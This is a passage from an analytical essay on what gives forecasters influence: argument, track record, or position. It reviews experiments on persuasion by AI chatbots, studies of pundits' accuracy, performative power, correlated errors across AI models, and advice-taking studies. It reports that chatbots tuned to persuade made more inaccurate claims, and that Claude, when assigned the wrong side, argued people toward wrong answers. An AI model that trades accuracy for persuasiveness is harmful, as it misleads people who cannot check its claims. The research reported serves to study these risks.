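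Because the researchers assigned the speed limit at random, this is better evidence than the correlations. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the claims from that of the messages' length and pace, but participants' ratings suggest that information mattered. The limit lowered their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their ratings of enjoyment by about half as much.

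Arguments also led people to act. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders, and no effect on a new decision about donating.

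### Persuasiveness and accuracy

If chatbots persuade with facts, it matters whether the facts are true. For the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues had a search-enabled model check 466,769 claims. The model rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive generally made them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average.

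The experiments don't support the idea that lies persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. False claims also didn't add to persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, offers a simpler explanation for the false claims: a chatbot under pressure to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using worse ones.

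In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so falsehood doesn't seem to help or hurt. Participants could barely tell the two kinds of claim apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

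This supports the argument view as a description of what persuades people. It also bears out Goldman's worry, because a forecaster with a bad argument and plenty of material may persuade readers as well as one with a good argument.

### How much of the effect is trust

Participants who hear 37 claims in 15 minutes can follow the reasoning, but they can't check many of the claims and have to take most of the facts on trust. So the experiments may show less about argument than they seem to, because the force of an argument built on facts depends on people's willingness to believe those facts.

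Suppose a depositor thinks a bank has a 10% chance of failing, and would raise that to 50% if certain that regulators had refused it a loan. A stranger says that they have. If the depositor gives the stranger's claim a 30% chance of being true, and would otherwise stay at 10%, their new estimate is

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%.

If they gave the claim a 90% chance, it would be 46%. The same argument moves the more trusting depositor three times as far.

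Researchers can test for this by keeping a message the same and changing its apparent source. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, conducted with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label reduced this effect by about one point compared with the human label, which is within the margin of error, and made no difference compared with no label.

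Both labels described the author as an expert, so the experiment compared two sources that participants had reason to trust. This limits its support for the interpretation that readers judge the message and ignore who wrote it. A message credited to a lobbyist, or to an AI with a reputation for inventing facts, might have been much less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues also chose issues on which few people had firm opinions, and planned the study to detect differences of three points or more. Older participants responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

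Other researchers have found larger penalties. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes skepticism towards AI-labeled text as a common finding. In one experiment it covers, participants judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when they thought an AI, rather than a health authority, had written them. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what researchers measure. People can say that a message is unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier work in which ratings of political messages did not reliably match the messages' effects.

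Labels only change what readers think of a source before they read its arguments. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had participants judge a source for themselves. Participants took a quiz and earned money for correct answers while a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to persuade them to choose one of two options. The partner argued for the wrong option on about half the questions, and participants knew only that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

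People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. With Claude arguing for the correct answer, people got 82% right, and with Claude arguing for the wrong one, they got 55%. The average of those two scores is just under 69%, so Claude's advice did not improve accuracy overall, but it still changed many of their answers.

But some participants came to trust Claude less. Those who stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it, and presumably concluded that it was wrong or lying, went along with it 60% of the time afterward, down from 73%. This could partly reflect the kind of person who resists bad advice, but people who resisted a human partner in the same way showed no such drop. So within ten questions, quiz takers were keeping a rough track record of the AI and trusting it less when it made errors.

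The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford expects something similar to happen on a larger scale. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), he argues that participants in these experiments give chatbots the benefit of the doubt, and that chatbots would lose their power to persuade if they proved unreliable. He points out that people have been able to fill books with lies for centuries without being able to make readers believe whatever they want.

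Whether he is right depends on whether readers notice the errors. The quiz takers could notice them because they already knew some of the answers, but participants in the political conversations mostly could not, and nothing afterwards would have corrected them.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little to the effect, a longer list might be more likely to include one that a given person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, the claims would work much like a credential, because someone who knows 37 facts about rail policy seems worth listening to, whatever the facts are. The experiments can't separate these explanations, so nobody knows how much of the effect comes from argument and how much comes from an impression of expertise that a chatbot can create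 in a few minutes.

Strangers with no track record moved people by about a fifth of the distance, which is evidence against the idea that a forecaster needs one to have influence. Credibility could still matter if readers extend some by default and withdraw it when they catch a mistake.

### From policies to forecasts

Nearly all of these experiments measure attitudes to policies, and a few measure attitudes to candidates. Whether the minimum wage should rise is partly a question of values, so arguments that change people's opinions about it may not change their estimates of whether it will rise, which is a factual question.

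The quiz offers the most direct evidence, because about a third of its questions were forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher on a given day or whether it would rain in Phoenix. Liu and colleagues report results with and without these questions, which allows a rough estimate for the forecasts alone. On the factual questions, 94% of participants chose the correct answer when Claude argued for it and 60% when Claude argued against it, a swing of 34 points. On the forecasts, where the researchers counted the answer that fit the recent trend as correct, the estimates are about 78% and 43%, a swing of 35 points. Claude's arguments apparently moved people's forecasts about as much as their factual answers. The participants were choosing between two answers and had little reason to care about most of the questions, so the results don't show how far a committed person would move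 on a forecast they cared about.

Forecasters also argue differently from the chatbots in these experiments. The chatbots had to persuade people of one side and could leave out anything inconvenient. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance has to explain why it might not happen. Chen and colleagues found that people changed their views less in conversations where the chatbot admitted uncertainty or trade-offs. Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders to words such as "absolutely" and "completely", although Hackenburg and colleagues found no such effect in their own conversations. If confidence persuades, an honest forecaster is at a disadvantage against an advocate, and experiments with advocates will overstate how persuasive the rationale for a forecast can be.

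The setting probably exaggerates the effect as well. Participants were paid for their time, and the typical conversation with a persuader in the debater experiments took 14 minutes. Someone who sees a forecast in the news may give it a few seconds. The closest match in the experiments is the single 200-word message, which moved people by 6 or 7 points. Larger models also had little advantage in that format. An AI forecaster that answers follow-up questions would be closer to the conversations.

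The fading matters more for distant events. Depositors deciding whether to join a bank run act within hours or days, before an argument loses much of its effect. If a voter talks to a chatbot in spring, most of the effect will be gone by November. A forecaster using argument alone to influence a distant event would have to keep making the case or reach people shortly before they act.

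## The case for fame, office and reach

According to the third view, differences in forecasters' influence come mostly from their position, meaning their fame, office and reach. To repeat an argument until people act on it, a forecaster needs a television slot, a newspaper column or a phone app, and few have any of these. On this view, accuracy and good arguments help mainly by winning a forecaster a better position.

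A forecaster's position can bring influence as well as readers. People who defer to an office give its forecasts more weight, and the office may also carry power over the event. When a central bank forecasts higher interest rates, for example, readers know that the bank sets them. An unknown forecaster who publishes the same forecast for the same reasons has neither advantage.

### Famous forecasters and their records

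In *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, Armstrong (1980) argued that people will keep paying for forecasts of change no matter how much evidence shows that nobody can predict it. He reviewed studies from finance, psychology, medicine and sport, and concluded that a little expertise makes forecasts more accurate but more adds almost nothing, so he advised hiring the cheapest expert.

One of his examples is Hamilton, an editor of the Wall Street Journal with a reputation for successful forecasting. The economist Alfred Cowles reviewed 255 of Hamilton's editorials and found 90 forecasts of changes in the stock market between 1902 and 1929, half of them correct. The forecasts were all in print, so any reader could have kept count, but Hamilton's reputation survived.

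Armstrong suggests that many clients want someone to blame more than they want accuracy. In 87% of cases, New York courts accepted psychiatrists' opinions about whether a patient was dangerous, although many studies had found that psychiatrists couldn't predict this. But clients don't always defer to experts. When experts forecast how many beds six Michigan hospitals would need, the administrators ignored any forecast that contradicted their own expectations, and the hospitals ended up with 50% too many beds. The experts' weight of advice was close to zero even though they had the contract and the title, so paying for a forecast is poor evidence of being influenced by it.

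Forecasting tournaments have since identified superforecasters, so Armstrong was too pessimistic about how many good forecasters exist. But he may still have been right that people will pay for forecasts despite evidence that the forecasters are inaccurate.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics to study whether more famous experts were more accurate. He gathered about 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to Marquette University Law School. On average, the predictions were only slightly better than random guesses. Doctorates, experience and access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy, and the more famous experts did worse than the unknown ones.

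Tetlock argues in *The problem with punditry* that the media favor the less accurate experts. He divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on several and qualify what they say. Hedgehogs make more mistakes but get more attention, because a confident prediction of disaster makes better television than a forecast of more of the same. Pessimistic experts gave an average probability of 70% to bleak scenarios that happened 12% of the time, while optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time. If they had given exactly those probabilities every time, their Brier scores would have been about 0.44 and 0.38, both worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%.

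These findings show who gets airtime, but not how far audiences believed what they heard. Tetlock argues that audiences can't see accuracy because no society has a widely trusted way of keeping score, and he expects people would read more accurate pundits if they could. That is close to the track-record view, applied to a world without leaderboards. But it may be optimistic about the audience. According to *Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006), Tetlock also describes experts, the media and the public as locked in a "symbiotic triangle" in which each depends on the others too much to give up the illusion.

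Fame may be unrelated to accuracy in some fields. In *Does Accurate Forecasting Get Attention?*, LeCompte found a correlation of −0.05 between the accuracy of 60 stock-market forecasters and the number of Google results for each in July 2011. The sample is small, and the average forecaster was right 48% of the time, so the public may have had little skill to reward.

### One big hit

Some forecasters become famous because of their record, but often the public remembers only the best part of it. The Dangerous Economist (2025), a blog, quotes two examples from the Wall Street Journal columnist Spencer Jakab. Elaine Garzarelli predicted the 1987 crash in a television interview and was for a while the best-paid strategist on Wall Street, but she then ran a series of mutual funds that performed poorly. Michael Burry became famous for predicting the housing crash, but anyone who bought an index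 fund on the dates of five of his warnings from 2019 onward would have made an average annualized gain of 34% over the following six months.

These later results could be bad luck, but Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so forecasters who consider all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to signals predict them more often, so they get more of them right, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

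Suppose an extreme event, such as a crash, occurs in five of every hundred quarters. A careful forecaster predicts one of the five and raises one false alarm. A reckless forecaster predicts three of the five but raises 38 false alarms. The careful forecaster is therefore wrong in five quarters and the reckless one in 40. But if the two types are equally common, a forecaster who correctly predicted the latest crash is three times as likely to be reckless as careful.

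Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in the interest-rate and inflation forecasts that the Wall Street Journal collected from professionals. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after a California manufacturer told him that it couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

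A client who mainly fears crashes might reasonably prefer the reckless forecaster, who catches three of the five, if false alarms do little harm. The result also doesn't count against track records as such, because the reckless forecaster looks good only to readers who see the hits and not the 38 false alarms. Denrell thinks well of Nate Silver, whose election forecasts were close to many others' but more precise.

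### Performative power

Airtime and search results are indirect signs of influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a direct measure, which they designed for firms that run algorithms, such as video platforms. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's behavior that it could cause by any action open to it:

P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

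Here z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f, such as switching to a different predictive model. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, E takes the expected value, and the sum runs over all N people. (Strictly, P is a supremum, because there may be no single best action.)

The same idea applies to the bank from the first section, which had a 30% base probability of failure. The forecaster's influence coefficient was 0.2, so each point between the forecast and the base probability moves the probability of failure by 0.2 points. Announcing 100% would raise it by 0.2 × 70 = 14 points, and announcing 0% would lower it by 6. The forecaster's performative power is the largest change they could cause, which is 14 points.

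The definition does not refer to accuracy or argument. In the model that Hardt and colleagues analyze, a firm has the most power when it is a monopoly and can tailor its decisions to each person. Two competing firms that offer interchangeable services may have no power at all, because people can leave. The researchers also prove that a firm's power limits how much it can gain by steering people, so a firm with very little power can hardly do better than learn from the data it already has. In this theory, then, a forecaster's ability to steer its audience depends on how easily that audience could go elsewhere.

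A forecast can affect people who never see it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The visitor has no track record to check or argument to consider, and the forecast changes what they do without first changing what they believe about the future.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power for online search. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged Google and Bing results during people's ordinary searches, and collected about 57,000 queries from more than 80 people over five months. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks on average. It lost more than half when moved down two places, and 66% when the lower position was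 combined with advertisements or shopping boxes.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service, partly by pushing rival services down the search results. The researchers ran the experiment to show how investigators could measure such power.

Because the extension chose the order at random, the page's quality can't explain the lost clicks. This is some of the best evidence that placement matters. But people may click on the top result because Google has usually put the best page there. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list trust in the platform among the possible causes, along with people's limited ability to process information. If trust is the main cause, part of the effect comes from Google's track record, and a new search engine with the same layout would have less power, though we can't tell from the experiment how much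 less.

### Many people and one AI forecaster

AI models could give a few companies this kind of position in forecasting. People who all consult the same forecaster are exposed to the same mistakes, so those mistakes don't cancel out as many independent ones do.

Suppose that 1,000 depositors each consult an adviser and give the advice a weight of 0.4. Each adviser's forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If every depositor has a different adviser and the errors are independent, the errors typically shift the depositors' average belief by only about 0.1 points. If all the depositors share one adviser, who is no more accurate or persuasive than the advisers in the first case, the typical shift is 4 points.

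Using several AI models may do little to solve this, because their errors can be very similar. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the 1,000 depositors each consulted a different AI model and the errors had a correlation of 0.77, the typical shift would be about 3.5 points, nearly as much as with a single adviser. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be 1.8 points.

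The standard formula for the number of independent forecasters to which k correlated ones are equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the correlation. Three models with r = 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1.3. Armstrong recommended consulting at least three independent experts and preferably six to ten. Someone who asks three chatbots may think they have followed this advice.

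The correlation somewhat overstates the problem. Two forecasters who give 50% to every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, since neither can know how the coin will land, and consulting someone else wouldn't help. The shared bias is more worrying, because all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which pushes everyone who relies on them in the same direction.

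Spiro also looked for signs that AI models had already influenced people. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the human forecasts moved toward the AI models' answers over the next few months, but they also moved toward the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro estimated that the human forecasts moved 0.023 points toward the models for each point of difference, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It also used forecasts that the models made in 2025, which nobody could have read in early 2023, so the study is weak evidence either way. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, because they were far more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best of the three models.

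Newer models also tend to forecast alike. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then searched for the best team of five forecasts. Removing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, even though Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 point, because each could replace the other. All five models used the same research process, which may have made them more alike than competing products would be. Mantic, FutureSearch and Preseen, for example, disagreed widely about the lawsuit question.

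Similar forecasts matter most if they lead to similar actions. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) warns that automated trading systems reading the same prediction-market price may all respond to it at nearly the same time, without any coordination. Variety among the systems may offer less protection than it seems to, because one model family can place most of the orders even when it makes up only a third of the traders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated a stock market with 15 AI traders, five from each of three model families. When they added explanations to a plain factual layoff announcement, the share of orders placed by the traders using Mistral rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. The group switched from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buys than sells.

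The wording of an announcement about new shares also changed which model families traded, but their reactions nearly canceled out. The models were small, and the researchers didn't estimate effects on price accuracy. The results are evidence that the wording of news can concentrate trading in one kind of model, but weaker evidence that this would move a real market.

### Central banks

Central banks combine office, reach and, in some cases, a good record. In *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?* (2011), the economist Paul Hubert tried to separate the three for Sweden, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, whose central banks publish their inflation forecasts promptly. He treats each private forecast as a mixture of the forecaster's own information and the central bank's forecast from the previous quarter. The central bank's share of the mixture is similar to a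 weight of advice.

Hubert gives two reasons why that share might be above zero. The central bank may have been more accurate than private forecasters, so following it improves their forecasts. Or its forecast may signal what the bank intends to do. A high inflation forecast, for example, may suggest that the bank is about to raise interest rates. Private forecasters could sensibly respond to that signal even if the bank's past forecasts had been worse than their own.

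The 2011 draft found that central banks influenced private inflation forecasts in Sweden, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only Sweden's central bank had been more accurate than private forecasters, and Hubert attributed part of its influence to that accuracy. The later version, *Do Central Bank forecasts influence private agents?*, finds influence in all five countries studied and no link between that influence and forecasting performance. In both versions, a central bank could influence private forecasts without being more accurate, but the finding for Sweden changed, which shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a forecaster's record.

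In these cases other people changed their forecasts, and the forecaster's office best explains why. But central banks publish long explanations with their forecasts, so their arguments may contribute too.

In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve's policymakers publish forecasts that, according to research Hubert cites, contain little information about future outcomes but do reveal something about future policy. Its staff produce more informative forecasts, known as the Greenbook, which the Federal Reserve keeps secret for five years. The better forecasts therefore reach almost no one while they could still have an effect, and the public ones are influential because of who makes them.

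### A newsletter, a poll and a house-price estimate

Joseph Granville, who held no office, wrote a stock-market newsletter. On the evening of January 6, 1981, his staff told subscribers to his early-warning service to sell everything. The next day the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 2.4% on then-record volume. The message offered hardly any argument. Granville was famous, partly as a showman, but he had also told his followers to buy in the spring of 1980, shortly before prices rose sharply.

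Granville then missed the long rise in share prices that began in 1982. In 1990 the Wall Street Journal printed another of his crash predictions, and the market "barely budged", in Jakab's words. A national newspaper reached many more people than a subscription service, and his name was still well known. The most obvious change was in his credibility, which suggests that credibility mattered more than reach in 1981. But two calls nine years apart are weak evidence, because the market may have been more nervous the first time.

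Ann Selzer's poll of Iowa is a clearer example of influence that came from a track record. On November 2, 2024, three days before the presidential election, the Des Moines Register published her final poll, which put Kamala Harris three points ahead of Donald Trump in a state he was widely expected to win. Traders on betting markets quickly lowered their estimates of Trump's chances nationally, though he went on to win Iowa by 13 points. The poll measured voters' intentions, but the traders treated it as a forecast because if Trump was in trouble in Iowa, he was probably in trouble in neighboring states too.

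Selzer held no office, and her 2024 Iowa poll came with little argument, but she had a reputation for being right when other pollsters were wrong. Her last polls in 2016 and 2020 had put Trump comfortably ahead in Iowa when others suggested closer races, and he won comfortably both times. An Emerson College poll released on the same day as her 2024 poll had Trump ten points ahead and attracted much less attention. This comparison is weaker evidence of her reputation's influence than it seems, because traders already expected Trump to win Iowa, and a forecast that matches what readers believe can't change their minds, whoever makes it.

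The poll moved betting prices, but there is no sign that it changed many votes. Many traders saw it and gave it a lot of weight, while the outcome depended on voters who mostly had other reasons for their choices. A forecaster can therefore strongly affect a betting market while barely affecting the event itself.

Zillow's Zestimate is closer to a pure case of reach. Zillow, an American property website, publishes this automated estimate of value for more than 100 million homes. It doesn't argue for the figures, and anyone can look them up for free. A seller who sees an estimate of $400,000 may be reluctant to ask for $370,000, and a buyer may be reluctant to offer $430,000. If both treat the estimate as a starting point, the sale price will be closer to it than it would otherwise have been.

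Zillow publishes its error rates, so the record might explain some of this influence. Its estimates are much more accurate for homes on the market than for other homes, partly because its model uses the asking price once an owner lists a home. The seller may have looked at the Zestimate before setting that price, and the buyer may have looked at both. An estimate close to the sale price could therefore mean that Zillow valued the home well, that it copied the asking price, or that the buyer and seller both followed the Zestimate.

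To measure how much Zillow's estimates affect sale prices, researchers need changes in the estimates that are unrelated to the homes, such as those caused by an algorithm update. Comparing the estimates with sale prices can't separate their influence from their accuracy.

### Separating the record from the position

In most of these cases, the effect of a track record is hard to separate from the effect of fame. Accurate forecasters tend to become famous, and fame brings them offices, columns and readers. Suppose an accurate forecaster reaches 50% of the relevant people, an inaccurate one reaches 5%, and readers give both a weight of 0.4. The accurate forecaster has ten times the influence. Someone comparing the two might credit the track record, although no reader considered it. The record mattered only by attracting an audience over the years, and a company that bought the same audience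 would have the same influence on the first day.

Influence can also improve a forecaster's relative record, even when forecasts aren't self-fulfilling. Hubert points out that if private forecasters know the central bank is more accurate, they may stop paying for their own research. Their forecasts then get worse, which gives them more reason to follow the bank. The bank's early lead could then last for years even if its own forecasts never improved.

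Weather warnings avoid some of these problems. A tornado warning can change how many people take shelter, but it can't change the tornado, so a forecaster's influence can't improve their track record. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues all official tornado warnings, so they carry the same authority everywhere. Most of these warnings are false alarms, but the proportion varies from place to place.

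The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation in a 2009 study and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, most likely because residents had learned to take warnings less seriously. If so, even an official forecaster with no competitors and sirens to reach the public loses influence when its record is poor. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. Residents also know the local record from living there, whereas someone choosing between AI forecasters would have to look up their records.

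A cleaner test would show people the same forecast, with the same reasons, from a forecaster of the same standing, and vary only what they know about the forecaster's past accuracy. Markets and elections almost never provide such a test, so the evidence has to come mainly from experiments, some of which directly compare the influence of status with that of track record.

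## What readers do when they can see past accuracy

Psychologists who study how people take advice have a standard experiment that comes close to this test. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The researchers work out the weight of advice from those three numbers:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|.

Suppose a student expects a share to close at 100 lira, the adviser says 110, and the student settles on 104. The student has moved 4 of the 10 lira between the two estimates, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. The researchers can give everyone the same advice and vary only what participants know about the adviser.

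The vertical bars make the formula measure the size of a movement but not its direction, so a student who distrusted the adviser and went down to 96 would also score 0.4. Some researchers also report a signed version, without the bars, in which that student scores −0.4. The signed version is the one that matters for the influence coefficient, because if half of a forecaster's readers move toward the forecast and the other half move equally far away from it, their average belief doesn't change.

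### Stock forecasts with good and bad records

*Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) reports four such experiments. In the first, 107 business students in Ankara looked at 30-week price charts of real companies on the Istanbul stock exchange, without the names or dates. For the first 12 stocks, two groups saw an adviser's forecasts for week 31 next to the actual prices. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.94% for one group and 14.94% for the other. A control group saw the prices but no forecasts.

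All three groups then made forecasts for 12 new stocks, received identical advice, and could revise their forecasts. Students who had seen the accurate record changed their forecasts by 4.37% on average, compared with 2.91% for those who had seen the poor record and 2.76% for the control group. The signed weight of advice was 0.42 after the accurate record and 0.18 in both other groups. If two advisers had the same reach and response, the one with the accurate record would have had more than twice the influence of the one with the poor record.

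The unsigned weights hardly differed, at 0.44, 0.42 and 0.39. In the group with the accurate adviser, the signed and unsigned weights almost match, so nearly all the movement was toward the advice. In the other groups, much of it was away from the advice. Students with the inaccurate adviser revised about 80% of their forecasts, as did those with the accurate one, but they seem to have treated the advice more as a reason to reconsider than as a number to follow. A few extreme weights may exaggerate this pattern, because even a small revision produces a large weight when the advice is very close to the first answer.

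Oddly, an adviser who had missed by 15% had as much influence as one the students knew nothing about. Önkal and colleagues suggest that neither group of students had any reason to trust the advice, so both largely kept to their own forecasts. If they are right, an adviser without a record already has so little influence that a bad record can't reduce it further.

The second experiment makes that harder to accept. It gave 93 other students advice without any track record. Some read that the advice came from a well-known financial analyst, some read that it came from a taxi driver, and a control group read nothing about its source. The signed weights were 0.47 for the analyst, 0.24 for the taxi driver and 0.40 for the unnamed source. The difference between the analyst and the unnamed source was within the margin of error. Önkal and colleagues interpret this as truth bias, a tendency to believe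 what one hears unless there is a reason not to.

Students gave unlabeled advice about the same 12 stocks a weight of 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.40 in the other. If 0.40 is the baseline, the poor record would have more than halved the adviser's influence, and the good record would have added almost nothing. The control group in the first experiment had just studied 12 price charts without help, which may have made them readier to rely on themselves. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different students, but it casts doubt on the idea that a bad record does no harm. The difference between the good and bad records is much more reliable, because it doesn't depend on a control group.

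### When record and status conflict

In the other two experiments, participants first saw 12 accurate or inaccurate forecasts, then received advice labeled as coming from the analyst or the taxi driver. One experiment used 65 students, and the other used 82 professionals who regularly gave or received financial advice. The table gives the signed weight of advice in each group.

| Adviser | Students | Professionals |
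|---|---|---|
| Analyst, accurate record | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Analyst, poor record | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Taxi driver, accurate record | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Taxi driver, poor record | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Among students, an accurate record raised the weight by 0.23 on average. Being an analyst rather than a taxi driver raised it by 0.07, which was too little to distinguish from chance in groups of 15 to 18 people. The analyst got no more weight than the taxi driver when both had poor records, but got 0.46 to the taxi driver's 0.31 when both had accurate ones. Status may therefore have mattered somewhat, but the experiment was too small to tell.

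Professionals responded to both the record and the title. An accurate record increased an adviser's influence by about 0.09 and the title of analyst increased it by about 0.11, so the analyst with the poor record and the taxi driver with the good one had almost the same influence. Önkal and colleagues suggest that professionals may attend to an adviser's status because they are sensitive about their own. They may also have seen too many successful analysts go wrong to be impressed by 12 good forecasts, though that would be a poor reason to trust the title instead. The figures for professionals are less certain than those for students because the averages exclude more than a quarter of the professionals' revisions, which moved away from the advice or overshot it.

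Neither group went by the title alone, contrary to what Armstrong's theory that people pay for experts regardless of their accuracy would predict. But Armstrong was describing clients who don't look at the record, whereas these participants saw it on screen shortly before they needed it. They also received no reasons with the forecasts, so they had little else to judge them by.

### Confident advisers

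Readers can't see most forecasters' records, so they have to guess how good a forecaster is. One clue is how confident the forecaster sounds. Psychologists call treating confidence as a sign of accuracy the confidence heuristic. A rival theory, the calibration hypothesis, holds that people trust advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy, so sounding confident reduces trust once people see an adviser make mistakes.

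*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested both by asking people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. In the first study, 184 participants, nearly all students, spread their probabilities over 14 ten-pound bands. They then heard from a fictional adviser, who they believed had seen a full-length picture. Some advisers were about 95% confident in the band they named and others about 30%. Half of the advisers were right about all of the first five photographs and half were wrong about all five, and participants learned the true weight after each one. Five more photographs followed without statements of confidence or feedback.

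The errors badly damaged the confident advisers' reputations. On a five-point credibility scale, inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if they had been confident and 2.84 if they had been hesitant. Confidence helped accurate advisers slightly, raising their score to 4.00 from the 3.67 that hesitant ones received. The calibration hypothesis predicts this pattern.

The weight of advice averaged 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence had no detectable effect on it. People can therefore think worse of a boastful adviser than of a modest one with the same record and still give their advice equal weight. Trust ratings and the weight of advice had a correlation of only 0.44, so surveys of how much people trust a forecaster are a rough guide to the forecaster's influence.

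Strikingly, an adviser who had been wrong five times out of five kept a weight of about a half. Someone whose 95% confidence was justified would miss five times in a row only about once in three million attempts. Participants may have kept listening because they believed the adviser had a better photograph. Sah and colleagues also used the unsigned formula, so anyone who deliberately moved away from a discredited adviser would have raised the average weight.

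The second study, with 377 participants, varied how easily people could find out whether the adviser was right. One group got the feedback free after each of five photographs, and the results were much the same as before. Accurate advisers had a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53, and confidence had no clear effect. Another group got no feedback, so its members could not tell which advisers were accurate. They gave confident advisers a weight of 0.93 and hesitant ones 0.60.

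A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, when the most a participant could win on a photograph was two. Only 44% ever bought any. Confident advisers were again more influential, with a weight of 0.77 compared with 0.54, although participants could have checked on them at any time.

Feedback was expensive and arrived too late to help with the photograph in question, so participants may have been sensible to skip it. But they also checked hesitant advisers more often than confident ones, buying feedback an average of 1.58 times when the adviser was hesitant and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Someone trying to catch bad advisers would do better to check the confident ones, because a single miss is strong evidence against an adviser who claims to be 95% sure, while one who claims to be 30% sure should miss most of the time.

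People who bought feedback gave confident and hesitant advisers nearly equal weight (0.67 and 0.68), while people who didn't buy it gave them 0.83 and 0.42. The buyers may have been more careful to begin with, so this comparison doesn't prove that checking removed the effect of confidence. The comparison between the free-feedback and no-feedback groups is better evidence, because Sah and colleagues assigned people to those groups at random.

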